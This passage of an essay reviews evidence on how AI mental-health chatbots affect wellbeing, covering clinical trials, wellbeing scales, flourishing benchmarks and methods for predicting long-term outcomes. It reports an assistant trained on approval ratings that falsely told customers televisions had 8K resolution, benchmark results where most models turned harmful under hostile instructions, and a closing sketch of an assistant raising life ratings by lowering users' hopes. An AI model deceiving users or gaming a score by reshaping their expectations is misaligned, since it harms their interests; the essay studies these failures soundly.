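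Among students who started at or above the PHQ-9 cut-off, 46.5% of the Kai group and 14.1% of the waiting list were below it after 12 weeks. Three months later the figures were 50.9% and 37.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance, and only 64% of all participants were still answering. These figures count only students who fell below the cut-off, so we can't tell from them how many got worse.

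Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The paper describes the trial as pre-registered, but it gives a registration date about a month after data collection began. Another paper by the team, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), reports 995 participants and nearly the same results. With the same design and dates, it appears to describe the same trial, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

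### The same exercises in a workbook

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 Americans with raised anxiety or depression scores either a generative AI chatbot app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. The workbook was a stronger comparison than a waiting list.

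Limbic ran a trial comparing its app with a workbook. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's did, and the groups had similar numbers of adverse events. A comparison based on engagement alone would have clearly favoured the app.

People who chose the app's guided AI sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Limbic's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, reports that 51.7% of users with the most exposure to the company's system recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. This difference could also reflect who kept using the system, since people who are getting better may be more willing to continue. The claim in the title comes from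 a separate study, in which clinicians rated the quality of therapy from transcripts without knowing who had conducted the sessions. Those ratings don't measure what happened to the patients.

### Where the evidence stands

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots, found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The benefit was 0.49 for depression and 0.43 for anxiety, but the anxiety estimate was so uncertain that the result could have been chance.

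The meta-analysis also reports a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true effect in a new but similar setting. It runs from −0.85 (serious harm) to 1.67 (a very large benefit), so a developer can't assume from the average that its chatbot helps. Part of the spread comes from combining very different problems, including nerves about speaking English and worry before a knee operation. None of the 14 trials had a low risk of bias, and only 7 of the 44 results included a follow-up assessment.

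In the same meta-analysis, chatbots meant to offer company and emotional support did considerably better than those meant to deliver information or exercises. But with so few follow-ups, some of the difference may be relief that later faded.

Reviews that include older, scripted chatbots also find more benefit for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and almost zero for anxiety. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found similar benefits for depression from AI-based chatbots (0.52) and scripted ones (0.59). Its estimate was no smaller when the comparison group had an active alternative (0.60) than when it had none (0.49), so weak comparisons don't explain the whole benefit.

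Whether benefits last is much less certain. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a meta-analysis of 18 trials that found small benefits for depression (effect size 0.26) and anxiety (0.19), but only two of the trials followed people up at three months. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effect at three months. With so few follow-ups, a modest lasting benefit could easily have gone undetected.

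As of autumn 2026, there is reasonable evidence that therapy chatbots reduce depression for a few weeks or months compared with no treatment, and weaker evidence for anxiety. The evidence for a longer benefit comes largely from the Kai trial, which researchers with no stake in the product should repeat. None of these chatbot trials followed people for more than three months after treatment ended.

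### Three people the scales can misjudge

The employee with the bullying manager scores 14 on the GAD-7 in January. With her chatbot's encouragement, she starts working from home whenever he is in, lets a colleague take his calls, and drops out of the project that would have got her promoted. By April her score is 5. That counts as reliable improvement and recovery from anxiety, but none of the seven items covers what a person has stopped doing. A patient halfway through exposure therapy might score worse. A scale of daily functioning, which McFadyen and colleagues included, would help. But keeping away from a bully can be sensible, so someone would still have to ask her what she has lost by avoiding him.

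Three weeks after her husband's death, a widow sleeps badly and feels tired and low nearly every day, which gives her 9 points on the PHQ-9. On more than half the days she also has no appetite, can't concentrate and takes no interest in anything, which adds 6. Her total of 15 is in the moderately severe range and accurately describes how she feels, but that doesn't mean anyone should try to lower it quickly. A system trained to lower PHQ-9 scores might steer her away from talking about her husband. A useless system would also look effective, since her score will probably fall over the year anyway. Still, bereaved people can develop depression that needs treatment, so a clinician would want to see her score, and above all her answer to the last item, which covers thoughts of death and self-harm.

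Many users of a general-purpose assistant have no disorder. Shoshani and colleagues cite typical PHQ-9 averages of about 2.5 to 3.5 for young adults in the general population. Someone who starts at 3 can improve by at most 3 points, half the change that counts as reliable, but could get worse by 24. Among healthy users, the PHQ-9 can therefore detect harm but hardly any benefit. The WHO-5 leaves more room for improvement. Kai users improved by 0.38 standard deviations on it over 12 weeks, compared with 0.19 on the PHQ-9, even though they started more distressed than most people their age.

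### Why use them anyway

Clinical scales are still the best validated tools for measuring whether someone is ill and whether they are getting better. Thousands of studies have used them, so a developer can compare a chatbot's results with those of drugs, therapists and workbooks. Their questions are also specific, so a man who believes that his chatbot has changed his life may still notice that he has slept badly for two weeks.

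In the Kai trial, 91% of the students in group therapy said the sessions were helpful, yet their average anxiety rose by 1.2 points, as much as in the waiting-list group. The sessions may still have helped, because the therapy group ended up with better depression scores than the waiting-list group. But a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown that the therapy was not helping with their anxiety.

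Clinical scales share the weaknesses of other self-reports. They are most useful for finding people who get worse, which requires large trials. If 5% of people normally deteriorate and a chatbot raises that to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Therabot, Kai and Limbic trials were all smaller. A company with millions of users could easily recruit enough people, but it would also need to keep measuring those who stopped using the product.

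## Eudaimonic measures: purpose, autonomy, relationships and freedom from craving

The employee with the bullying manager does feel better now that she avoids him. Her feelings respond mainly to what happens during the week, so the promotion she won't get and the skills she won't learn don't upset her from day to day.

Eudaimonic scales are meant to measure that kind of loss, but they vary widely. *The Joyful Life* cites a count of at least 45 methods covering 63 constructs, so two studies that both report "eudaimonic wellbeing" may have measured different things.

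### Ryff's six dimensions

The psychologist Carol Ryff published the best-known set of scales in 1989. In *Psychological Well-Being Revisited* (2014), she recalls that most research in the 1980s measured happiness and life satisfaction and paid little attention to what wellbeing consists of. She looked for points of agreement between Aristotle and later thinkers such as Carl Jung, Abraham Maslow and Viktor Frankl, and arrived at six dimensions. For each, she described a high and a low scorer, then wrote statements for people to agree or disagree with. The sample statements below come from an 18-item version, as quoted in *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* and *Physical activity and sedentary behavior profiles among prisoners in an open prison*.

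| Dimension | High scorers | Low scorers | Sample statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Resist social pressure | Rely on others' judgement for important decisions | "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions" (agreeing lowers the score) |
| Environmental mastery | Manage daily life and find or create settings that suit them | Feel unable to change their surroundings | "I feel I am in charge of the situation in which I live" |
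| Personal growth | See themselves improving over time | Feel bored and stagnant | "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth" |
| Positive relations | Have warm, trusting relationships | Feel isolated | "Maintaining close relationships has been difficult and frustrating for me" (agreeing lowers the score) |
| Purpose in life | Have goals and a sense of direction | Find little meaning in life | "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them" |
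| Self-acceptance | Accept their good and bad qualities | Wish they were different | "I am pleased with how things have turned out so far" |

*Can We Increase Psychological Well-Being?* notes that the theory behind life satisfaction doesn't cover the standards by which people judge their lives. Ryff, by contrast, specified in advance what counts as doing well. Someone who has come to expect little will find it harder to agree that she is growing than that she is satisfied.

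The employee would probably lose points on personal growth. Her environmental mastery score is harder to predict. She can't change her manager, which fits Ryff's description of a low scorer, but high scorers create settings that suit their needs, and she has arranged to be at home whenever he is in the office. Her answer will depend on whether she thinks this solves the problem or avoids it.

The number of questions also affects reliability. Ryff's original scales had 20 statements per dimension, and she now recommends 14, with seven as the minimum. Many researchers use an 18-item version with only three per dimension. In *Disease Acceptance and Eudemonic Well-Being Among Adults With Physical Disabilities*, the three purpose-in-life statements had an internal consistency of just 0.32, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. The figure is low partly because Ryff and her colleagues chose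 each dimension's three statements to cover different parts of it. Even so, a developer who adds the 18-item version to an app can't learn much from one user's purpose score.

### Basic needs and thriving

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory has a shorter list. According to the theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to function well, wherever they live. In a common questionnaire based on it, people rate statements such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" and "I feel that the people I care about also care about me".

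For Ryff, autonomy is largely independence from other people's opinions, whereas for Deci and Ryan it means acting willingly. A woman who gladly lets her sister choose her flat might score low on autonomy in Ryff's sense and high in Deci and Ryan's. The difference matters for AI assistants because people often hand decisions to them.

A chatbot user's relatedness score can rise without any change in their human relationships if they count the AI among "the people I care about". In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a warm AI came to see it as more of a friend. Researchers can keep the AI out of the score by saying explicitly that the question is about human beings.

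The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, which Rong Su, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published in 2014, measures both kinds of wellbeing. Its 54 statements cover relationships, engagement, mastery, autonomy, meaning, optimism and ordinary happiness. Zhang and colleagues used only six of them in their survey of Character.AI users: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. None of the six concerns purpose, mastery or autonomy, so the survey cannot show whether heavy users had lost their sense of purpose or begun to let others run their lives.

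Few studies of chatbot users have measured eudaimonic outcomes. One exception is a trial by Zhao and colleagues in which people took a break from AI assistants. The researchers found later gains in competence and autonomy, but they examined many outcomes, so these gains could be due to chance.

### Measuring attachment and equanimity

Ryff's scales come from Western philosophy and psychology. Other researchers have tried to measure what Buddhists mean by freedom from craving. Baljinder Sahdra, Phillip Shaver and Kirk Brown published a Nonattachment Scale in 2010. People rate, for example, how far they can let go of regrets or enjoy something pleasant without needing it to last forever.

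Equanimity is an even-minded attitude towards pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A 16-item scale from 2021 measures how much people accept their experiences and how little they react to them automatically. Another scale, from 2020, gives separate scores for staying calm and for "hedonic independence", which is how little a person feels driven towards pleasant things.

These instruments measure parts of duḥkha other than pain, which distress ratings and symptom scales already cover. The statement about enjoying something without needing it to last is close to duḥkha as change, and so is hedonic independence. If the employee comes to depend on her evening chats, her distress rating at bedtime will be low, but an honest answer about needing them would show the dependence. Duḥkha as conditioned existence is the hardest to measure. Statements about not clinging to an ideal life come closest,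 but in the Buddhist analysis most people don't notice this background strain, so they can't report it.

Craving also tends to become obvious only when the thing craved is missing. A man who has never lost access to his chatbot may sincerely say that he could do without it. How distressed he gets on a day when the service is down would be better evidence of whether he could.

### Awareness, connection, insight and purpose

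*The plasticity of well-being* (Dahl, Wilson-Mendenhall and Davidson, 2020) proposes a framework of four parts of wellbeing that people can train: awareness (attention to one's surroundings and inner life), connection (care for other people), insight (knowing how one's thoughts and feelings shape experience) and purpose. According to the Mind & Life Institute, the framework draws on contemplative literature as well as modern science. Awareness and insight are the main additions to Ryff's list, and they correspond roughly to the mindfulness and wisdom that Buddhists consider necessary for ending suffering.

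In *Healthy Minds Index* (2024), Kral, Kesebir and colleagues, including Dahl, Wilson-Mendenhall and Davidson, turned the framework into 17 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. They started with 97 statements, interviewed 32 teenagers about the wording, and tested later versions on several thousand American teenagers and adults. *Development and validation of single-item experience sampling measures of wellbeing in teens* has since added single questions for the same four domains, which people can answer when prompted during the day.

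Insight was hard to measure. When adults answered twice, two weeks apart, the agreement between their scores was 0.85 for purpose but only 0.50 for insight. With these figures, the smallest reliable change is 0.9 points for purpose and 1.4 for insight. A user's three insight answers would have to rise by five points in total, out of a possible 12, before a developer could be confident that the user had changed. Insight may really vary from week to week, or people may be poor judges of their own, since someone with little insight is badly placed to notice the lack.

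The index also had almost no correlation with distress among adults (−0.01), which is strange for a measure of wellbeing, though it correlated at 0.49 with the WHO-5, the general wellbeing questionnaire. One possible explanation is that some people agree with whatever they read. Kral and colleagues avoided statements where agreeing lowers the score, so these people would score high on both the index and distress, which could hide a real negative relation. Whatever the cause, a system meant to reduce suffering can't use this index in place of a symptom scale.

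The employee would score worse on some of the statements for judging her situation correctly. She would disagree with "I like all of the people that I see from day to day", because her manager humiliates her. Another statement is about being able to change how one feels about a situation by changing how one thinks about it. That skill is useful when a train is late, but a chatbot could raise her score on both statements by persuading her that her manager means well.

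### Scoring replies for flourishing

Some organisations now score AI systems on how well they support flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed attempt, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Gloo, a technology company serving churches and other faith groups, built the benchmark with the consultancy Valkyrie Intelligence and contributors from the Bible publisher Biblica.

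The benchmark tested 28 models on 1,229 questions. Five of its seven dimensions come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program: character, relationships, happiness, meaning and health. Financial stability comes from a longer version of the Harvard measure, and the team added faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed answers, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest require written advice. AI judges, including GPT-4o mini, take the role of experts in each dimension and answer yes-or-no questions about the advice, such as whether the user could act on it. Each answer is weighted, and the penalty for promoting harmful behaviour is large enough to reduce the score to zero.

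Each dimension gets three scores: one for fixed answers, one for advice, and one for what advice on other topics does for it. Hilliard and colleagues combine them with a geometric mean, which for n scores is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

and combine the seven dimensions in the same way. Scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60, so a model can't easily make up for a weak area with a strong one.

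OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and the average was 60. No model reached 90, a target the team calls somewhat arbitrary. Faith had the lowest average, at 35. Without faith, o3's score rises to 78. That six-point difference comes from counting faith as a component of flourishing, whereas Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard program, regards religious community as a route to it.

The component scores are more informative than the ranking. Below, o3 appears next to Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

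| | o3 | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health: fixed answers correct | 78% | 23% |
| Health: score for written advice | 92 | 88 |
| Money: fixed answers correct | 94% | 26% |
| Money: score for written advice | 89 | 78 |

The small model did about as well on the health exam as someone guessing among four options, yet the judges rated its health advice almost as highly as o3's. The advice questions may have been easier than the exams. But the judges were very probably rewarding a helpful manner that requires little knowledge, and users might do the same.

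GPT-4o mini averaged 85 for its written advice about character but got only 6% of the fixed-answer moral questions right, far worse than guessing. That low result probably comes from the format of the questions or how the team marked the answers, and it pulled the model's overall character score down to 34.

HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, founded in 2024, focuses on how a model treats the user (Rumage, 2025). Its 800 situations include a teenager worried about their body and someone under pressure in an unhealthy relationship, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. The scores cover respect for the user's attention, empowerment, honesty, safety and longer-term wellbeing. The team tested 15 models with their normal settings, with instructions to follow humane principles, and with instructions to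 disregard them. All 15 behaved acceptably with normal settings, but ForkLog reports that 67% turned harmful when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well under those instructions.

That is useful to know because companies that build companion apps write instructions for somebody else's model, and a model that gives way to one hostile sentence offers their users little protection.

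### Why a score for a reply is not a measurement of a person

A chatbot's reply, "That sounds frightening, but it's very unlikely to be serious", might be exactly right for a woman asking for the first time about a lump that her doctor has already checked. The same reply might keep the man with health anxiety seeking reassurance for another night. A benchmark gives the reply one score and, like a preference model, can't distinguish the two cases. A reply that declined to reassure him a thirtieth time might even score zero on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, because Hilliard and colleagues give the minimum score to replies that defer or don't answer.

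Longer test conversations only partly help with this. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* describes ImpactBench, for which researchers tested ten models in 48,540 multi-turn conversations and human experts reviewed results. But the users were simulated, so the tests could not show whether a person later made a real change, such as leaving a job.

Hilliard and colleagues defend their AI judges by citing research in which such judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. That supports using the judges to predict what human readers would think of a reply, but it doesn't establish that users who follow the advice end up with more purpose or better friendships. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to use a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for six months and give everyone Ryff's scales before and after. If users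 of the high-scoring model did better, there would be some reason to trust the benchmark as a quick early test. Until then, these benchmarks are best for catching replies that are plainly bad for almost anyone.

### Whether there are two kinds of wellbeing to measure

Separate eudaimonic measures may be unnecessary if people who feel good nearly always function well. Corey Keyes, Dov Shmotkin and Ryff compared the two in about 3,000 American adults in 2002 and found a correlation of 0.84. In 2016 David Disabato and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 in an international sample of more than 7,000 people, and concluded that the usual questionnaires measure a single thing. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which would otherwise make the scales look more distinct than they are.

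Such high correlations are unsurprising. Friends and interesting work make people happy, and *The mediating role of university mattering* describes a theory in which good feelings help people build lasting resources. Cheerful people may also rate themselves highly on everything.

But a correlation of 0.96 still leaves exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve, the share of people who are above average on one and below average on the other is

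arccos(correlation) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. That comes to 18% for a correlation of 0.84 and 9% for 0.96. An app with a million users like those in the international study would have about 90,000 such people, though many would be close to average on both.

A correlation across people at one moment also doesn't show that changing one score will change the other. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, but losing weight doesn't make them shorter. Similarly, a chatbot that soothes people every night might improve how they feel without changing their sense of purpose, even if the two normally go together. The two may already diverge with age. Ryff reports that purpose and personal growth tend to decline in later life, while Hilliard and colleagues cite a study of 22 countries in which happiness and life satisfaction were highest in older age groups. These results come from different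 samples, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The choice of scale also matters. The Healthy Minds Index correlated at only 0.49 with the WHO-5 among adults, or about 0.54 after correcting for measurement error. Much of the Healthy Minds Index, such as caring about the problems of people all over the world, has little to do with feeling cheerful. So the evidence against there being two kinds of wellbeing is strong when researchers add Ryff's dimensions together and survey people once, but much weaker for individual dimensions in a trial, which is where a developer would want to use them.

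### Whose idea of a good life

On Ryff's autonomy scale, high scorers resist social pressure and low scorers rely on other people's judgement for important decisions. But in many families, consulting one's parents about a marriage or a job is a mark of maturity. A Buddhist might also question rewarding a positive attitude towards the self, since Buddhist doctrine holds that no permanent self exists.

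Researchers have translated Ryff's scales into more than 30 languages and often found the same six dimensions. This suggests that people elsewhere understand the questions similarly, but they may not share the ideal behind them. Deci and Ryan's version of autonomy applies better across cultures, because someone who willingly follows her parents' advice still counts as autonomous. The Center for Healthy Minds, which Davidson directs, acknowledges that researchers still have to study how the newer framework applies across cultures.

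A developer who trains a system to raise eudaimonic scores risks pushing a view of the good life on people who didn't ask for it. If a widow wants company at three in the morning, a chatbot that asks about her goals would be paternalistic and unkind. But the developer can measure eudaimonic wellbeing without training the system to maximise it. They can ask volunteers about purpose every few months and look for groups whose scores fall, without ever having the chatbot raise the subject in conversation. They can also let people say which dimensions they care about, and give less weight to the rest.

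### Serene or defeated

Non-attachment and equanimity scales have a more specific weakness, which is that resignation can also produce high scores. After a year of evening chats, the employee might say that she accepts events as they come, no longer gets worked up about her manager, and doesn't need a perfect job. Her scores would be excellent whether she had stopped needing his approval or had given up.

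Buddhists have long known that equanimity can be confused with indifference. The *Visuddhimagga* describes the near enemy of equanimity as an indifference that comes from not understanding. The two can look the same to an observer and on a questionnaire.

Using several scales together helps. The table gives the changes one might expect in each case.

| Measure | She no longer needs his approval | She has given up |
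| --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety | Lower | Lower |
| Non-attachment and equanimity | Higher | Higher |
| Personal growth and purpose | Steady or higher | Lower |
| Environmental mastery | Steady or higher | Lower |

The measures in the first two rows can't distinguish between freedom from craving and resignation, though those in the last two might. But a low mastery score can also accurately reflect a bad workplace rather than any fault of the person answering. And a person who has lowered her hopes far enough may also lower her idea of growth, and truthfully answer that she is growing as much as anyone could expect.

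A researcher should therefore ask about things that don't depend on her standards, such as whether she has applied for another post this year, what she turned down and why, and whether she would take the transfer if someone offered it tomorrow. If she says yes at once, she has probably wanted it all along, and her calm came from believing she couldn't have it. A no is harder to interpret, since she might be content where she is or no longer able to picture herself anywhere else.

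## When the measures disagree: combining them and deciding whose judgement counts

The employee with the bullying manager may say she would take a transfer tomorrow, even though her anxiety score has fallen to 5 and she thinks highly of her chatbot. A developer who knew all three things would still have to decide whether the chatbot had helped her.

### Three people on six measures

The table gives plausible, invented results for the three people over a year.

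| Measure | Man with health anxiety | Widow | Bullied employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | Every night, for longer each month | Most nights in spring, rarely by autumn | Every evening all year |
| Approval rating | High | High | High |
| Momentary relief | 35 points a night, but distress on opening the app climbs from 70 to 80 | 20 points a night, while distress on opening the app falls from 80 to 45 | 25 points a night, with distress on opening the app steady at about 65 |
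| Symptoms | Health anxiety worse, GAD-7 little changed | PHQ-9 falls from 15 to 6 | GAD-7 falls from 14 to 5 |
| Eudaimonic score | Environmental mastery lower | Purpose low at first, then recovers | Growth and purpose lower |
| Later judgement | "It got me through" | "It kept me company when nobody else was awake" | "It was a great comfort" |

All three people rate the chatbot highly at the time, feel better after each conversation and are still grateful a year later. A company that collected only those measures would conclude that it had served them equally well. If it also measured engagement, it would count the widow as its only failure.

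The widow's results are what we would expect if relief was the right help. She feels better each night, she is less distressed each month when she opens the app, and she uses it less as the rest of her life recovers. Her grief would probably have eased anyway, but comfort can be worth having even if it doesn't speed up recovery, and nothing suggests that it harmed her.

The man's results point to idiot compassion. He gets the most relief of the three, but he starts out more distressed each month and needs longer conversations. The employee's results point to it too, though it is easier to miss because her symptoms improve while her life gets narrower.

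Such patterns are grounds for suspecting idiot compassion, but they don't prove it. The dying patient on morphine shows much the same pattern as the man, and nobody accuses her nurse of idiot compassion, because the nurse has nothing better to give. The accusation is fair only if comfort replaced something that would have done more good. The man could have had exposure therapy, but the employee had a better option only if someone would have given her the transfer. A developer could learn about people like her by randomly giving half of them a version that comforts them and also asks about the transfer.

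Combining the measures into one score can hide a loss on one of them. Suppose a developer expresses each measure as standard deviations of improvement and takes the average. The employee gets 1.0 for relief, 1.0 for symptoms and −0.8 for growth, which averages 0.4. After her first month, the widow gets 1.0 for relief and 0 for the other two, which averages 0.33. The combined score puts the employee ahead and hides her decline in growth. It is safer to set a minimum for each measure and investigate whenever a group of users falls below one. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that experts from 15 online platforms distrust elaborate combined scores because staff can't explain why the number moved.

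### Whose verdict should win

Setting weights or floors means deciding whose judgement of a person's life counts.

One reason to follow the user's present wish is that she has to live with the result. The employee knows her rent, her manager's temper and how much more humiliation she can take this month, while the company knows almost none of this. A company that routinely answered requests for comfort with questions about people's careers would be steering many people's lives without being asked to.

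But a person's wishes can rest on mistakes, and her own later judgement can correct those without handing the decision to anyone else. She would need to know what happened to her, and ideally what would have happened otherwise. As the philosopher L. A. Paul has pointed out, though, some experiences change what people value. The later self may then judge by standards the earlier one would have rejected, and it isn't obvious which self's judgement should count.

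Clinicians have a reason to trust neither a patient's wishes nor his hindsight, because depression can distort both. A man in the middle of a depression may believe that he deserves no help and that nothing will ever change, and after a year he may think he was always like this. He can still report that he wakes at four every morning and has stopped eating lunch, and symptom scales rely on answers of this kind.

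An ideal of flourishing is most useful in cases of adaptive preference, which the economist Amartya Sen described among people in lasting deprivation. Such people may be satisfied both now and later, and free of symptoms. If every standard depends on what people have come to expect, nobody can object to how little they have. Someone who believes that a good life includes skill, friendship and real choices can object, and so can the people themselves once they hear the idea.

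Buddhists would say that compassion needs wisdom about causes. The same kind words help the widow and worsen the man's fear because different things keep their distress going, and a helper who understands this needn't wait a year for a survey. In a story from the Pali commentaries, a woman named Kisā Gotamī carried her dead son from house to house, begging for medicine. Without soothing or correcting her, the Buddha asked her to fetch a mustard seed from a household where nobody had died, and by the time she had knocked on every door she understood that every family had lost someone. This is the most attractive of the five positions and the hardest to use, because it depends on a helper who really understands those causes. A confident but wrong theory of causes can do harm, as the psychologists who debriefed disaster survivors discovered, so even a wise helper's judgement has to be checked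 against what happens afterwards.

The five positions disagree less than one might expect. All of them allow the widow her comfort. For the man, only his wish at bedtime favours answering him again, and many people with his problem say they want to stop asking. The main dispute is over the employee, supposing she has given up and says she is content. Her wish and her hindsight both favour leaving her alone, and on the anxiety scale she has recovered, but by the standard of flourishing she has lost something. A Buddhist teacher would want to know whether her calm came from insight or despair, and might add that the promotion would never have satisfied her.

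So the positions differ on whether a contented person can be wrong about her own life. Who may act on that judgement is a separate question. Someone can believe that the employee is worse off and still hold that a company has no right to talk her out of her contentment.

It therefore makes sense to base each kind of decision on a different judgement. Within a conversation, the user's wish should normally prevail unless someone is in danger. An assistant's default behaviour also affects people who never expressed a wish, so developers should use later judgements and symptom scales to set it. If purpose or growth falls across a large group, developers have good reason to investigate, but not to steer individuals.

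### Asking again, and predicting instead of waiting

The simplest way to use slow outcomes is to randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and ask how they are some months later. This compares whole versions, so nobody has to work out which reply caused the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a developer needs about 6,300 answers for each version. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users twice in 2026, six months apart, 28% answered the second time. At that rate, the developer would have to enrol about 22,400 people per version.

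A developer can't wait six months over every change, so another approach is to predict the late outcome from early signs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the standard method. It needs past data on people whose early signs and late outcomes are both known. From these the researcher learns

surrogate index = average late outcome for people with given early signs and background

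and then calculates the index for everyone in a new, short experiment. The difference in its average between the two groups is the predicted long-term effect.

Suppose that among past users, each 10-point fall in distress at two weeks was associated with 4 more points of wellbeing a year later, and each extra evening a week with friends was associated with 3 more. A new chatbot lowers distress by 10 points more than the old one, but its users spend half an evening less a week with friends. The predicted gain in wellbeing a year later is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points.

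The prediction depends above all on surrogacy, the assumption that among people with the same early signs and background, which chatbot they had doesn't help predict how they end up. This could easily fail here. Past users may have calmed down because their lives improved, while the new chatbot may calm people by distracting them. If that calm brings no lasting benefit, the true effect is a loss of 1.5 points. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy can't be tested when one set of data lacks the late outcome and the other lacks the treatment, as is usual. The method also requires that the new experiment assigned people fairly and that early signs predict late outcomes equally well in both sets of data.

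Hidden causes are another problem. People with supportive families may calm down quickly and also do well a year later, so the calm predicts later wellbeing without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that the index then overstates long-term effects. It also warns that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such cases.

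The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, learned the relationship between early and later results from three other places, and came close to the true long-term effects using only the first six quarters of data. But they were predicting later employment from early employment, and being calmer at bedtime isn't related to a better life in that way.

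That difference is consistent with the platforms' experience. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that it is hard to find a better predictor of a long-run outcome than a short-run measure of the same outcome. A developer interested in wellbeing at one year should therefore probably measure wellbeing at four weeks, even roughly, before trying to build a prediction from clicks.

The same experts think that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. At Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Reversals tend to occur when a company changes the quality of what it shows. After YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group without the change. Replacing soothing replies with candid ones also changes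 quality, so developers should expect a higher rate of reversals than Netflix's. The platforms were also mostly predicting use and revenue. Even a perfect prediction that the man with health anxiety will still be using his chatbot in six months would not show that he will be better off.

### Training on hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), train an assistant on judgements made in hindsight. In ordinary training on ratings, the judge rates a reply by guessing how things will turn out, so the assistant can raise its rating by making the judge too optimistic. In RLHS, a simulated user acts on the advice, a model simulates the result, and the judge rates the reply only after seeing that result.

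In one study, researchers trained small open-weight models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with a larger model acting as both customer and judge. Under ordinary training on the shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' purchases got worse. One assistant learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

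Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a shopping task with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
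| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants would have looked equal on immediate ratings alone. This is strong evidence that, at least for purchases, hindsight can remove a fault that approval ratings can't detect.

Emotional support is harder to rate in hindsight than shopping advice. Checking whether a television has 8K resolution is easy, but to rate a reply to the employee, a model would have to simulate her next year at work. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can contain errors without rewarding the assistant for deception, provided that the simulator doesn't see the conversation and the assistant can't influence the simulator. That works when advice matters only through what the customer buys, but a comforting conversation can also change what a person fears, hopes for and puts up with. A simulator that never saw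 the conversation would miss those effects, and one that did see it could be misled by it. The simulator's own mistakes would also still affect training. If it assumed that every request for a transfer succeeds, the assistant would learn to push people into asking for one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation.

### How to raise a long-run score without helping anyone

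A score taken a year later is harder to inflate than a thumbs-up, but it can still go wrong once an assistant learns from it. Suppose people rate their lives out of 100 by how far they fall short of what they hope for:

life rating = 100 − (g − x)

where g is the life a person hopes for and x is the life they have. The employee has an x of 40 and a g of 90, so she gives a rating of 50. An assistant can help her prepare a request for a transfer, which has a 40% chance of raising x by 15 points. The expected gain is 6 points. Or it can remark, kindly and often, that most managers are like hers and few people enjoy their work. If that has an 80% chance of lowering g by 20 points, the expected gain is 16 points. Training on the yearly rating would favour the kind remarks, although nobody at the company intended it. Asking again after two years wouldn't expose the problem, and she might sincerely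 thank the assistant for helping her to be realistic.

A rule against lowering people's hopes would also do harm, because a man who has waited six years for his former wife to return may need to stop hoping. If he does, it matters whether he then sees his situation more accurately and whether he could still choose otherwise, and a rating of his life can't show either.

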